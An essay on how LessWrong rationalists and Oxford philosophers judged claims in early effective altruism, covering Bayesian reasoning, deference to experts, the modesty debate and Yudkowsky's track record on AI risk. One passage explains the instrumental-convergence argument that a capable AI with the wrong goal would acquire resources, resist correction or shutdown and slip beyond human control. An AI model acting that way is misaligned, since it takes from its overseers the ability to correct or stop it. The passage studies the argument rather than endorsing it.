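# How LessWrong Rationalists and Oxford Philosophers Judged Claims in Early Effective Altruism, and What Their Mixing Did to the Assessment of AI Risk

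## The two communities and how each decided what to believe

Effective altruism is a movement and a field of research whose members try to work out which ways of helping others do the most good, and then act on the answer. It took shape between about 2006 and 2016, and two groups did much to shape it. The rationalists gathered online, around the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong and the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on artificial intelligence (AI). The Oxford philosophers worked at the university's Future of Humanity Institute and in Giving What We Can, a society of donors. Members of both groups came to argue that advanced AI might destroy humanity, at a time when few people in universities or governments considered the idea. The two groups had different ways of deciding whether to believe such claims, but by the early 2010s these had begun to mix.

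### People, places and dates

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish-born philosopher, founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 as a three-year project with money from James Martin. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, an insider's history, Anders Sandberg (2024) counts only three salaried researchers besides the director in the early years. They worked first on the ethics of human enhancement, then increasingly on risks to humanity's survival. AI became a main subject around 2011.

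Overcoming Bias started in November 2006 as a group blog about how to bring beliefs closer to reality despite overconfidence and wishful thinking. It had a few dozen authors, but according to its *About* page, most posts came from Yudkowsky and from Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. Early in 2009 Yudkowsky moved to a new sister site, LessWrong, and Hanson kept the old one. Yudkowsky's essays from those years, the Sequences, became the community's common reading. In 2000 he had also co-founded the Singularity Institute, which was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013.

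Giving What We Can came from a different concern, global poverty. In 2009 the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord decided to give away a large part of his income, and he and his colleague William MacAskill set up a society for people willing to do the same. It had 23 members at its launch that November (Giving What We Can, 2019). Within a year 64 people had joined, with pledges of $21 million, according to Giving What We Can's account of its origins. A careers organisation, 80,000 Hours, followed in 2011. The two needed a legal parent, the Centre for Effective Altruism, which dates its founding to the same year in *Our history*. MacAskill recalls in *The Definition of Effective Altruism* that seventeen people chose the term "effective altruism" by a vote in December 2011, but Anthis (2022), in *Some Early History of Effective Altruism*, traces the phrase back to at least 2003.

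### What the Oxford institute had to do with the blogs

The two groups were in contact from the blog's first month. The LessWrong Wiki's entry *Overcoming Bias* lists posts by Hanson on 20 November 2006, Bostrom on 21 November and Yudkowsky on 22 November. *Transhumanist philosophers want to help you overcome your biases*, an outside blogger's notice of 23 November, described the new blog as part of the Oxford institute.

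Describing Overcoming Bias as "part of" the institute overstated the connection. The blog's introduction presented it as a forum "brought to you by" the institute, but said that neither the institute nor the university endorsed the opinions in it. People who wanted to write for it sent their essays to Hanson's address in Virginia. By his own account, Hanson became a research associate of the Oxford institute at about the time he started blogging. But the bloggers later stated that none of the organisations they listed as supporters had paid them to blog.

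LessWrong had the same arrangement, at least for a while. Yudkowsky (2009), in *About Less Wrong*, credited the site to the institute in the same words and with the same disclaimer, while the software company Trike Apps hosted it. The post is dated February 2009 but describes a discussion area that the site opened later, so the line about Oxford may be a later addition too.

The institute lent Overcoming Bias its name and some of its people, but there is no sign that it vetted the posts. Sandberg classes the blog as outreach and calls it a seed of LessWrong, which seems about right. Yudkowsky, in turn, spoke at the institute's 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks and wrote a handbook chapter with Bostrom on the ethics of AI. In December 2012, staff of the institute and of MIRI discussed their plans over breakfast after an AI conference in Oxford.

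By then the readerships overlapped as well. In a 2014 survey of effective altruists, 31% had first heard of the movement through LessWrong. In a 2016 survey of LessWrong users, 664 of 3,060 respondents called themselves effective altruists. The people in this overlap who worried about AI form the merged community, which used the habits of both groups to judge claims.

### The claim about AI

The argument for worrying about AI begins with the possibility that engineers will one day build a system that outperforms people at planning, science and persuasion. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal, so such a system would not necessarily be wise or kind, and it could pursue something that people would find worthless. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same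 means, because a system can usually achieve more of its goal with more resources and will achieve little if somebody switches it off. A capable system with the wrong goal would therefore tend to acquire resources and resist correction, even without any malice towards humans, and if it were capable enough, humans would be unable to stop it.

Bostrom set out both theses in a 2012 article, and Sandberg describes this work as formalising discussions already under way among people concerned with AI safety. Orthogonality removes the reassurance that an intelligent machine would necessarily have good goals, and instrumental convergence gives a reason to expect trouble. Neither gives a probability. To conclude that catastrophe is likely, one also needs premises about how a machine acquires its goals, how quickly its abilities grow and whether it would resemble a single agent with one long-range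 aim. The engineer Eric Drexler, who joined the Oxford institute in 2011, later disputed the last premise while working there. He argued that many tasks do not require an agent-like system with goals, and that an economy of separate AI services could deliver much of the benefit with less risk.

In 2008 or 2012, nobody could test the claim about AI risk by experiment, because no existing system came close to the one in the argument. There were also no past events of this kind from which to estimate a frequency. People had to rely on their general habits for judging claims, which differed between the two groups.

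### Epistemic culture

Sociologists call such habits epistemic cultures. Karin Knorr Cetina's 1999 book *Epistemic Cultures* compared two kinds of laboratory science. The particle physicists she observed worked in collaborations of hundreds of people and spent years studying the errors of their own detectors before they announced anything. The molecular biologists worked in small laboratories, often alone at a bench, and when a procedure failed they tended to vary it until it worked without first finding out why it had failed. Both fields produced reliable knowledge, but they differed in what counted as careful work and who could vouch for a result.

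The term "epistemic culture" applies easily to groups without laboratories, such as bloggers and philosophers. Here it means the shared habits by which a community produces, checks and accepts claims to knowledge. These habits are more a matter of routine than of stated theory, so two people may hold the same philosophy of probability and still differ over whether to publish a numerical estimate and whose objection should make them change it.

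### Probability as a state of mind

Among the rationalists the most visible habit was to attach probabilities to beliefs and revise them by Bayes' theorem, a rule that goes back to the eighteenth-century English minister Thomas Bayes. The rule is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 1% is the same as odds of 1 to 99. The likelihood ratio states how many times likelier a piece of evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Then:

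posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose someone gives a claim a prior probability of 1%, then meets evidence that is ten times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds go from 1:99 to 10:99, which is a probability of 10 / (10 + 99), or about 9%. This is much lower than many people expect because false claims far outnumber true ones to begin with. Take 10,000 claims, of which 100 are true. If the evidence turns up for half of the true claims and a twentieth of the false ones, it turns up for 50 true claims and 495 false ones. Of those 545 claims, about 9% are true.

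A second piece of evidence of the same strength would bring the odds to 100:99, or almost even, provided it is independent of the first. If it only repeats the first, the odds should not change. This matters when a startling claim circulates among friends, because ten people who have read the same essay do not provide ten independent pieces of evidence.

The theorem does not supply the prior. The same evidence, with a likelihood ratio of ten, raises a prior of 0.1% to about 1% and a prior of 10% to about 53%. Two people can therefore apply the rule correctly, agree on the strength of the evidence and still reach very different conclusions. The prior for a disease can be taken from records, but no such records exist for the end of civilisation by AI, so people have to use their judgment for both the prior and the likelihood ratio.

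The rationalists assigned probabilities even to events that would happen once or never, because they took a probability to describe a person's state of mind. Frequentists instead define it as a long-run frequency, like the share of heads in many tosses of a coin, and the present century can't be repeated. On the rationalists' view, the claim is already true or false, and the 9% measures how strongly someone believes it, given what they know. One of the sample posts Yudkowsky offered to newcomers on LessWrong is titled "Probability is in the Mind."

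Such a degree of belief, or credence, is still open to criticism. One test is coherence. Someone who is 60% sure of rain tomorrow and also 60% sure of no rain should be willing to pay 60 pence for each of two tickets, one paying £1 if it rains and the other paying £1 if it does not. They spend £1.20 and collect £1 whatever the weather. The other test is calibration, which requires that about 70% of the claims a person gives a 70% chance turn out to be true. This test is much less useful for someone forecasting a single event decades away than for a weather forecaster, who gets a result every day.

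Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher, worked out the betting view of belief in the 1920s, decades before the blogs, and it has long been a standard position among philosophers who study probability. The rationalists contributed by using it every day and in public, putting numbers on questions where academic authors more often gave none.

Effective altruists took up the habit and also used expected value to make decisions. The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. By this measure, a one-in-ten chance of saving a thousand people is better than the certainty of saving fifty. Small probabilities can also matter if the stakes are high enough. A 1% chance of a catastrophe that would kill seven billion people comes to 70 million expected deaths, so anyone who accepts the 1% has a strong reason to drop other work. It therefore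 matters a great deal whether the 1% estimate has any basis.

The effective altruists later also took up the rationalists' practice of mutual criticism, in which readers openly pick apart one another's studies and arguments. The rationalists' early essays leaned on experimental psychology, but in the 2010s many of the field's best-known results failed when other psychologists repeated the experiments, including the finding that people walk more slowly after reading words connected with old age. Rationalists became less hopeful about training individuals out of their biases and turned their attention to mutual criticism. Effective altruist groups, unlike most movements, have since offered five-figure prizes for the best criticism of their own work.

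### Two sets of norms

The table sets the usual practice on early LessWrong beside that of the Oxford philosophers. It describes tendencies, and many people departed from them.

| | Rationalists on LessWrong | Oxford philosophers |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of work | A blog post, often one of a series | A journal paper, chapter or book |
| Who may speak | Any registered user may comment; 20 points of "karma" open the main page | In print, anyone whose manuscript editors and referees accept; in practice, mostly people with university training |
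| What earns standing | Readers' votes and a name for clear reasoning | Publications, citations and appointments |
| When criticism comes | After publication, in public, often within hours | First from colleagues and anonymous referees, before publication; printed replies can take years |
| How confidence is expressed | As a percentage or a bet | As a conclusion that holds if certain premises do |
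| How a question closes | Readers stop contesting a post, and later posts link to it as settled | Often it stays open, with several positions in print |

LessWrong used a simple voting system to judge posts and comments. Each vote on a main-page post changed its author's score by ten points, and each vote on a comment changed it by one. The software hid comments from most readers once they fell to minus three. Users could cast downvotes only up to four times their own score, so that people who never wrote anything could not vote others down. Editors chose posts for the front page based on new content and clear argument as well as popularity. The system was quick and open to clever strangers without degrees. But the score measured what readers liked, and voters did not have to know anything about the subject. Points earned on one topic also counted on every other.

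Journals send manuscripts to experts in the subject, so peer review is weaker at judging whether a new topic counts as a subject at all. Sandberg recalls that members of the Oxford institute felt strong pressure to write papers that other academics would recognise as academic work, and that they sometimes did less relevant research to pay the bills. The institute produced 40 journal papers between November 2005 and July 2007, besides five books and dozens of chapters and articles. Sandberg quotes a LessWrong comment explaining to potential donors that, without unrestricted money, the institute had to chase academic grants, which pulled it away from the questions it thought most important.

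The last row of the table perhaps matters most for a claim about AI. The ethics of human enhancement was the Oxford institute's first large topic, and its researchers spent years producing papers, workshops and edited volumes on it. By the end of the 2000s, in Sandberg's telling, the wider debate had settled into several fairly fixed positions without reaching a consensus. That is a respectable result in philosophy, because a reader can see the drawbacks of each position. It is less helpful to someone who has to decide what to do next year. If the answer is right, the LessWrong habit of treating a question as answered and building on the answer suits that person much better.

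### Where the contrast is too neat

Effective altruism grew out of more than these two communities. Anthis, who took part from 2008, names four that converged between 2008 and 2012: the rationalists, the Oxford organisations, GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded in 2007, and Felicifia, an online forum for utilitarians. GiveWell's habits were closer to those of an investment analyst. Ord and MacAskill were both active on Felicifia, so the Oxford philosophers knew how to argue in a forum thread.

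Some of the bloggers were professional academics. Hanson's university biography, *Robin D. Hanson*, lists more than ninety academic publications, and a commenter on Overcoming Bias counted at least four professional philosophers among its contributors. Anyone could comment on the blog, but Hanson chose who could post. Some writers worked in both communities. Carl Shulman and Katja Grace both joined Overcoming Bias as co-bloggers in 2012. Shulman published journal papers with Bostrom, including one on races between AI developers, and Grace led a much-cited survey of AI researchers with colleagues from the Oxford institute.

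On the Oxford side, Bostrom is the largest exception. In a post on Overcoming Bias, he proposed that people unsure which moral theory is correct decide how to act by imagining a parliament in which each theory holds seats in proportion to their credence in it. Toby Newberry and Ord published a full technical report on the idea only in 2021. People at the institute also used explicit probabilities. Participants in its 2008 workshop on existential risk gave their own estimates of the dangers in a survey, and Ord later published numerical odds of catastrophes.

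The institute was also unusual within Oxford. Sandberg lists credentials, mainstream acceptance and "the normal academic game" among the things it played down. He admits that it came to think and communicate differently from the philosophy faculty around it, and that its members several times misjudged how colleagues elsewhere in the university would take what they said. The faculty stopped the institute from raising money and hiring in 2020, and it closed in April 2024.

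## Deciding whether to trust one's own reasoning or other people's

Someone who came across the claim about AI around 2010 could work through the argument and accept its apparent conclusion, or find out what well-informed people thought and stay close to that. Yudkowsky's essays encouraged readers to follow a careful argument even against expert opinion. Nick Beckstead, a philosopher at the Oxford institute, wrote the fullest early case for staying close to other people's judgment and published it on LessWrong.

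### Science and Bayes

*Science Doesn't Trust Your Rationality* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes how science gets fairly reliable results from scientists who are attached to their own theories, without training the attachment away or appointing supposedly impartial judges. Scientists who want their theory to win have to make a new prediction and test it, and they win only if others get the same result. This gives them a reason to risk being wrong and, because a failed replication is embarrassing, a reason to report honestly. The group ends up somewhat more trustworthy than its members. If researchers play politics, massage their statistics or stop repeating each other's experiments, the results get worse, but gradually.

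The drawback of relying on experiments is that a good argument settles nothing until somebody has run one. Yudkowsky held that a correct probability calculation already gives the rational answer. His usual example was quantum mechanics. In the many-worlds interpretation, every possible result of a measurement happens, each in its own branch of reality. In the older view, the possibilities "collapse" into a single result. The standard versions predict the same measurements, so an experiment can't easily decide between them. Yudkowsky thought many-worlds was so much simpler that anyone using Bayesian reasoning should accept it without waiting for an experiment.

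Readers still disagree about whether Yudkowsky meant Bayes to overrule science. Some took him to be proposing that Bayesian reasoning replace the existing scientific method, since the profession ought to adopt it if it reliably gives individuals better answers. Others think he wanted to keep the institution of science and meant only that an individual who finds a clear conflict between the two should side with the Bayesian calculation. He warns that letting Bayes override the verdict of science is "not a trivial step", and that the rules of science exist because people deceive themselves. But he closes by daring readers to say whether they are going to believe in "collapse fairies" or think they are smarter than that. The second reading fits better, since he never proposes to abolish experiments.

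Even on the narrower reading, the individual has to know that the calculation is correct, which is hard. Solomonoff induction, the ideal Yudkowsky had in mind, covers every hypothesis that a computer program could express and gives shorter programs more weight. No computer can carry it out in full. People consider only the hypotheses that occur to them and set the priors by feel. Someone who thinks of five ways a disaster could happen and misses five ways it could fail to happen may do the arithmetic perfectly and still be far off. With AI, there was also no experiment to test the claims, so people who followed the scientific rule could not reach a verdict, and those who trusted the calculation could not check it.

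### Picking out the right contrarians

Most people cannot assess every argument, so they have to decide whom to believe. Yudkowsky (2009), in *The Correct Contrarian Cluster*, suggested judging people by the unpopular views they get right. People who hold one unpopular view probably tend to hold others. Some enjoy being contrary and may also believe in homeopathy. Others investigate questions carefully and accept unpopular answers, so their opinions on other questions are worth having.

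To tell correct contrarians from the rest, Yudkowsky wanted a few unpopular views that were certainly correct. He chose three: atheism, the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, and the denial that there could be "zombies" physically identical to people but without consciousness. One could then poll ten thousand intellectuals on a long list of unpopular views and see what else the people who got these three right believed. If they were much more likely than other contrarians to believe in cold fusion, he would look into it further. He also imagined phoning a thousand economists, asking each about many-worlds, and checking whether those who accepted it made different predictions about the economy. He knew of no such survey. He saw the method as a supplement to analysing the arguments themselves, which he mostly preferred.

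One reader asked how someone who can't follow the mathematics could be certain of many-worlds when physicists who can follow it disagree. Yudkowsky answered that the anchors have to be true but need not be easy. But then whoever picks the anchors must already know the answers, and if that person is wrong, the poll will select people who share the mistake. Yudkowsky also conceded in the essay that his three anchors had more in common with each other than with a subject like nutrition, so it is unclear why someone who gets them right would be a good judge of nutrition or AI.

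### Beckstead's rule

Beckstead (2013), in *Common sense as a prior*, recommends believing what a broad group of trustworthy people would believe if they had your evidence and were trying to be accurate. He calls their shared standards "elite common sense". There are three steps:

1. Find out what people who are trustworthy by widely accepted signs think about the question.
2. Work out what information and analysis you have that they lack.
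3. Estimate what they would conclude if they had it, and move towards that.

Beckstead would choose whom to trust by signs that many people would accept, such as academic or business success, or achievement in any field where accurate predictions decide who wins. As a rough guide, he suggests the top tenth of people with an Ivy League-level education. He rules out choosing people because they impress you personally, since they are likely to share your blind spots. Specialists' opinions count to the extent that this elite would defer to them. It would normally defer to physicists about physics, only partly to economists, and even less to philosophers.

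He also gives people's conclusions more weight than their stated reasons. In one of his examples, Javanese villagers treated children's night blindness by dripping the juice of roasted lamb's liver into their eyes. They then fed the children the rest of the liver, but did not regard this as part of the cure. Liver is rich in vitamin A, so the practice worked even though the villagers' explanation was wrong. For the same reason, he gives little weight to winning a debate. A brilliant creationist could easily out-argue a schoolchild who believes in evolution, but the child should hardly change their mind. He thinks persuading a wide range of impressive people by fair means is better evidence for an unusual view.

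Beckstead agrees that elites are often wrong, but asks whether one's own judgment is any better. Learning that most people think badly about philosophy doesn't give someone a reason to trust their own hunches about it unless they have evidence that theirs are better. He admits that the rule is weak when people refuse to consider a subject seriously, or when acting against received opinion could bring huge benefits, risks little and will show a result fairly soon.

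Applying this rule to his own readers, he expected the elite to take LessWrong and effective altruism more seriously if it knew more about them, but not seriously enough to justify high confidence in many of their unusual views. In the comments he added that following the rule meant being more sceptical of philosophical arguments and of ways of doing good that strike most people as weird, and giving more respect to the causes that large foundations already support. He did not think it meant ignoring the distant future, because better education or government now would probably help later generations cope with their problems. He thought that putting the expected long-run benefit at almost exactly zero was a strong claim, and contrary to common sense.

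### The AI claim in 2012

In 2012, Beckstead's first step offered little guidance on the claim that advanced AI could be catastrophic. Most successful, well-educated people had no considered opinion, and the AI researchers they would have deferred to seldom discussed the matter. In 2008 and 2009, the field's American professional association convened a panel on long-term questions, whose members were mostly sceptical about a sudden explosion in machine intelligence and about large-scale loss of control.

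The second step adds the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses, which few of these people had encountered. The third is to work out how they would judge those theses. The natural way to find out was to explain the argument to many computer scientists, economists and officials and see who changed their minds. Until somebody had done that, the rule allowed some credence in the claim and perhaps a modest research effort, but not the belief that catastrophe was likely. Beckstead's exception for bold bets did not clearly apply either. The potential benefit was enormous and a few salaries cost little, but nobody would learn for decades whether the bet had been right.

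Yudkowsky's procedure starts with the argument: someone who finds the theses sound and sees no good reply from the experts should believe the theses. Someone who can't judge the theses can ask what the correct contrarians think. In 2012 this was a poor test, because LessWrong readers could pick up both the anchor views and the worry about AI from the same essays. When a commenter objected in 2009 that publishing the anchors would encourage people to profess them, Yudkowsky agreed that one obviously shouldn't use them to poll LessWrong.

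Yudkowsky and Beckstead argued about AI in the comments under Beckstead's essay. Yudkowsky suggested asking physicists who accept many-worlds about "friendly AI", meaning AI designed to have good goals, which he considered an obvious way to reweight opinion. Beckstead said this would break his rules because most people don't recognise acceptance of many-worlds as a sign of trustworthiness, and added that people should choose their signs in advance and stick to them. Yudkowsky also thought that AI researchers had very little motive to find good answers about friendly AI.

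On that last point, Beckstead's essay partly supports him. Beckstead trusts opinions less when people have little incentive to be accurate, and he says he wouldn't necessarily expect them to strive for accuracy when the consequences are far in the future. But he would still want evidence that the critic is trying harder and doing better, ideally evidence that would convince outsiders. In 2012 the people worried about AI had very little evidence of that kind.

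Yudkowsky and Beckstead also disagreed about how far an argument may move someone. Yudkowsky told Beckstead that he was happy to treat elite opinion as a starting point. For quantum mechanics, he put the elite's prior for a single world at around 40% and his own posterior, after allowing for simplicity, below 1%. That moves the odds from 2:3 to 1:99, so the argument from simplicity has to count as evidence of at least 66 to 1 against a single world. Evidence of the same strength would raise a 1% credence in an AI catastrophe to 40%. Under Beckstead's rule, the trustworthy group sets the size of the update as well as the prior, so nobody may give an argument that much weight merely because they find it compelling.

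The group's view can be hard to determine, though. Wei Dai, another commenter, gave the example of a copy-protection system for Blu-ray discs. Film studios relied on it, and an analyst expected it to hold for ten years, but somebody broke it within about a month of the first protected discs. Dai suspected that most cryptographers privately thought such systems hopeless and that the studios' executives never heard this. Beckstead replied that if the executives couldn't learn what the specialists thought, they should have relied on what a broad range of able people would think. Yudkowsky would have asked one respected cryptographer. He worried that, with this much freedom in choosing the elite, people could pick an answer and then find a group that agreed with it.

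### Hallquist and Alexander

In 2015 the blogger Topher Hallquist, an effective altruist who had donated to work on AI risk, called LessWrong hostile to scientific rationality and accused it of crackpot tendencies. His main argument, directed at Yudkowsky's 2008 essay, was that people are not ideal reasoners, so they need the rules of science even if an ideal reasoner might not. He compared dropping those rules to calling for anarchy because Superman would make the police unnecessary. He also argued that science may be the only way for ordinary people to make progress on hard questions, and that outsiders who want to improve on the experts usually have to become experts first.

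The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2015) replied in *Contra Hallquist On Scientific Rationality*. He agreed that Yudkowsky was often overconfident, but thought Hallquist had misread him. Yudkowsky had told readers of his quantum essays that many physicists disagreed, and had advised them to check a textbook or ask a physicist. He also had not said that cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of later revival, was certain to work. He gave the core technology alone an 80 to 90% chance of working. He thought the weakest link was whether humanity would survive long enough to revive anyone, and declined to estimate the probability of that. In a survey of LessWrong users, those who had signed up for cryonics gave it an average 12% chance of working.

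Alexander's broader defence was that clear thinking is a skill separate from knowledge of a field, and that experts need it too. Two of his mentors, both among the leading psychiatrists in his state, gave him opposite answers to the same questions about treatment, and each was sure that the evidence was plain. His patients could not wait fifty years for studies to settle the matter. He also pointed out that everyone sometimes overrules scientific evidence. A well-conducted meta-analysis of experiments on psychic powers reported a result with a probability below 1.2 in ten billion of arising by chance, yet hardly any scientist believes it, because the prior probability is so low. This is a fair point, but in that example Bayesian reasoning leads to the same conclusion as the scientific consensus. It doesn't help much with a case like AI in 2012, where the calculation led to a different conclusion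 from that of most experts.

Diet is the more telling example. In the 2009 essay, Yudkowsky said nutrition scientists had killed millions by ignoring their own experiments, and used this to show why finding the correct contrarians mattered. He relied on the journalist Gary Taubes, who blamed refined carbohydrates for obesity. Alexander judged about half of Taubes's claims wrong, a quarter right but already well known, and a quarter both right and neglected. He also showed that official American advice had since moved against sugar and away from limits on fat, so Hallquist had been too dismissive. Alexander's estimate gives Taubes a decent record for a contrarian, but it supports much less certainty than Yudkowsky had shown in using the example.

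Unearned confidence can build up like this without anyone noticing. No experiment or event has settled many-worlds or the argument about zombies, so a person who counts both as successes, and trusts their own judgment more as a result, is relying on that same judgment to decide they were right. Later research did bear on one of the unpopular views, with mixed results.

### The modesty debate of 2017

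In the comments, Alexander said he knew nobody with a principled way of finding a middle ground between trusting one's own proof completely and deferring completely to the majority. Two years later Gregory Lewis, a British doctor active in effective altruism, argued for almost complete deference in his essay *In defence of epistemic modesty*. He wrote that people should usually give very little weight to the view they personally find most convincing, and instead adopt something close to an idealised consensus of experts.

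Lewis's case begins with two people who are equally good at arithmetic and get different answers to a sum. Neither can favour an answer merely because it is their own, so each should move to the midpoint between the two. A person should move further if the other is better at arithmetic, and further still if a thousand such people give the other answer. Lewis still wanted people to think for themselves. They could keep and report the credence that seemed right to them, but act on a separate credence that took everyone else's into account.

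Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people cannot go on disagreeing if they start from the same prior and their current probabilities are common knowledge between them. The result does not hold if their priors differ. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, a LessWrong post, identifies the common prior as a major crux of some arguments for modesty, and traces a defence of it to Hanson. Hanson argues that people should take into account how they came by their priors. Someone born with an optimistic temperament could as easily have been born with a gloomy one, and which one they got is not evidence about the world. The post concludes that the argument is not clearly right but deserves careful thought.

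Yudkowsky attacked modesty as a general policy in his book *Inadequate Equilibria*, which came out within weeks of Lewis's essay. He thought people should look at the incentives in each field. Outsiders can rarely predict share prices in the short run, because anyone who knew better could trade on that knowledge and move the price. Central bank governors, however, lose no money when they are wrong, and no outsider can profit by correcting them, so a mistake can last for years even when other people understand it.

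Yudkowsky's main example was the Bank of Japan. From reading economists' blogs, he had concluded that its policy was far too tight. When new leadership loosened it, he pointed to real growth of 2.3% and said that output had been falling before. But Japan's economy had also grown in 2010 and 2012, before the leadership changed in 2013, and one country's growth over a short period can't show what caused it. The bloggers may well have been right about monetary policy, but the episode is weak evidence that he could tell they were.

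The test of incentives also gives mixed results for AI. Universities and companies rewarded researchers for making systems more capable, and hardly anyone's career depended on asking whether success would be dangerous, so researchers' silence about danger was weak evidence that there was none. But people who raised money to prevent an AI catastrophe also had an incentive to find the arguments that one was likely enough to worry about convincing.

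### Whether to defer to Yudkowsky

By 2022 many members of the merged community were deferring to Yudkowsky, who had told them to think for themselves. That April he published a post suggesting that humanity was almost certain to lose to AI and might as well die with dignity. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher who had worked at the Oxford institute, noticed that the post caused a great stir even though it contained few new arguments. He took this as a sign that people gave weight to Yudkowsky's beliefs apart from the arguments for them. Garfinkel (2022) responded with *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, which listed Yudkowsky's earlier predictions.

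As a young man in the late 1990s, Yudkowsky expected molecular nanotechnology to arrive by 2010 and, by default, to wipe out humanity. Around 2001 he thought his small team would probably build an AI beyond human level by about 2008 or 2010. In 2008 he was confident that a single project could leap far ahead of the rest of the world without much computing power. Garfinkel added that Yudkowsky had treated the early arguments about AI risk as nearly decisive despite their large gaps. He also listed Yudkowsky's use of "coherence arguments", theorems that Yudkowsky took to show that a capable AI would pursue a goal consistently. Garfinkel concluded that people should give Yudkowsky's estimate of the risk no more weight than that of any other capable person who had spent a reasonable time on the subject.

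Garfinkel called his examples cherry-picked. After the discussion, he wrote that he had not properly defended his conclusion about how much to defer, and that he might drop the coherence example altogether. But he still saw a pattern of dramatic and overconfident prediction. He rejected the excuse that everyone wrote foolish essays at school, since few teenagers or twenty-year-olds decide that a technology will soon kill everybody and found an organisation to prevent it. He also denied that being first to an idea makes someone the best judge of it. Pioneers know the subject well, but they may be attached to their theory, and they may have been early only because they became confident too quickly.

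Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, thought the whole method was mistaken. He argued that people who do pioneering work will get some big claims wrong, and that cautious people have cleaner records largely because they have said less. He agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but even after correcting for that, he would give Yudkowsky's general outlook a good deal of weight. He also noted that effective altruists had moved strongly toward Yudkowsky's views over a decade. That shift is better evidence for those views if it happened because of the arguments than if it happened because of Yudkowsky himself, and the cause was in dispute.

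Ngo also doubted that the exact numbers mattered much. He thought a funder choosing among very uncertain projects would seldom decide differently if Yudkowsky was 90% sure of something and the right figure was 45%. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, answered with the example of work against engineered pandemics. Such work protects the long-term future only if AI does not destroy humanity anyway, so a 50% chance of AI catastrophe halves its value. A 99.99% chance, the figure Shah had heard attributed to Yudkowsky, divides its value by ten thousand. Ngo replied that one shouldn't take single numbers from a person at all, but should consider what each outlook implies one should do, give each a share of one's resources, and look for a compromise. Shah found that reasonable. The size of the shares still matters, though, because cutting one person's share from a half to three tenths moves a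 fifth of the budget, and a track record is one of the few things that could justify the cut.

### Counting one opinion many times

Deference is less reliable when people copy each other. Beckstead appeals to the statistical fact that a crowd can be more accurate than its members. If eleven people each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 75% of the time. With 101 people the figure is about 98%. But if ten of the eleven repeat what the eleventh thinks, their unanimous answer is right only 60% of the time.

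Most real cases lie in between. Suppose *n* people each estimate a number, their estimates are equally accurate, and the errors of any two have correlation *r*. Their average is then as good as the average of this many independent people:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

For a hundred people and a correlation of 0.1, that comes to about nine. At a correlation of 0.5 it is only two.

The formula applies to Beckstead's elite as well as to the merged community. Beckstead says it rarely matters exactly whose opinion one consults, partly because most people defer to others more trustworthy than themselves. This makes his rule easier to use, but it also means that the elite contains far fewer independent judgments than people. If hundreds of AI researchers ignored the danger in 2012 because their colleagues did, they had not each examined the argument and rejected it.

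People in the merged community copied opinions from one another. A newcomer might hear from five friends that AI catastrophe was likely, without knowing that two had taken this view from Yudkowsky and the other three had taken it from those two. Ngo warned of such chains in his reply to Garfinkel. He worried mainly that people who adjust their opinions towards everyone else's before stating them will seem more reliable than original thinkers, who will then lose influence.

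It helps if people say which of their beliefs they worked out themselves and which they took from others. Beckstead, and later Lewis, advised keeping track of the two separately. *Ingroup Deference*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests a further correction. If a community's view was unusual from the start, its members should move back towards outsiders' views, because their agreement may only reflect who joined. The worry about AI had been unusual from the start, but in 2012 most outsiders had never looked at the argument, so a member who made this correction would have been moving towards people who had no considered view.

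## Deciding when a philosophical question is settled

Yudkowsky could use the rejection of zombies as a test of good judgment only because he considered the question settled, though academic philosophers were still publishing arguments on both sides. He called his method for settling such questions "dissolving" them, and he thought poorly of academic philosophy for leaving so many open.

### Dissolving a question

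If a tree falls in a forest and nobody hears it, does it make a sound? Two people can agree that the tree shakes the air and that nobody hears it, and still give opposite answers. A careful philosopher would point out that they mean different things by "sound". Yudkowsky (2008), in *Dissolving the Question*, accepts this but thinks the philosopher stops too early, because the difference in meaning doesn't explain why the two people felt they had something to argue about.

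Yudkowsky uses a small network to illustrate how a mind might store a category. Outer units stand for particular features, such as vibrating air and a person hearing something, and all of them connect to a central unit for "sound". The central unit is useful because the features usually occur together, so the mind can guess the rest from a few. In the empty forest, the air vibrates but no one hears it. Every outer unit has a known value, but the central unit could still be on or off, and he proposes that from the inside this feels like an unanswered question. Someone who understands the mechanism should have nothing left to ask. Yudkowsky admits that real brains are far more complicated.

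He then asks readers, as homework, to describe the mental steps that produce the debate over free will, without arguing for either side. An account of how belief in free will helped hunter-gatherers have more children would not count, because it gives a reason for an illusion without showing how the brain creates one. A chess program gives an idea of the kind of answer he wants. The program is deterministic and will output one particular move, but to find that move it has to examine every legal move as something it could do. A mind that chooses by a similar search would experience its options as open, even if physics had already fixed the result.

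This is a demanding standard, and it directs people towards psychology, where they can check their guesses. But explaining why people believe in something does not always show that it doesn't exist. Light and neurons explain why someone believes there is a cup on the table, and the cup is still there. A person could also accept the chess account completely and still wonder whether anyone deserves punishment for a choice that physics determined.

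It is also hard to tell when a question has been dissolved. Yudkowsky says that truly dissolving one produces an unmistakable feeling, and that any lingering dissatisfaction means there is more to do. He adds that people can believe they have finished when they have only refuted a mistake. The feeling may help the person doing the thinking, but it gives nobody else a reason to treat the question as settled.

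### The complaint about philosophy

In August 2008, in a post called "Against Modal Logics", Yudkowsky explained why he made so little use of academic work. Modal logic adds symbols for "possibly" and "necessarily" to ordinary logic, with rules for reasoning about them. Philosophers often read "possibly" as "true in at least one possible world". Yudkowsky objected that the symbols are exact but nobody has explained the notion of possibility they rely on. If a philosopher defines what a person could do as the set of futures that person could realise, "realise" still needs explaining, and somebody building an AI out of transistors needs to know what computation it refers to. He wrote that philosophy "doesn't resolve things, it compiles positions and arguments", which was little help to someone who had to implement an answer and for whom a wrong one might be fatal.

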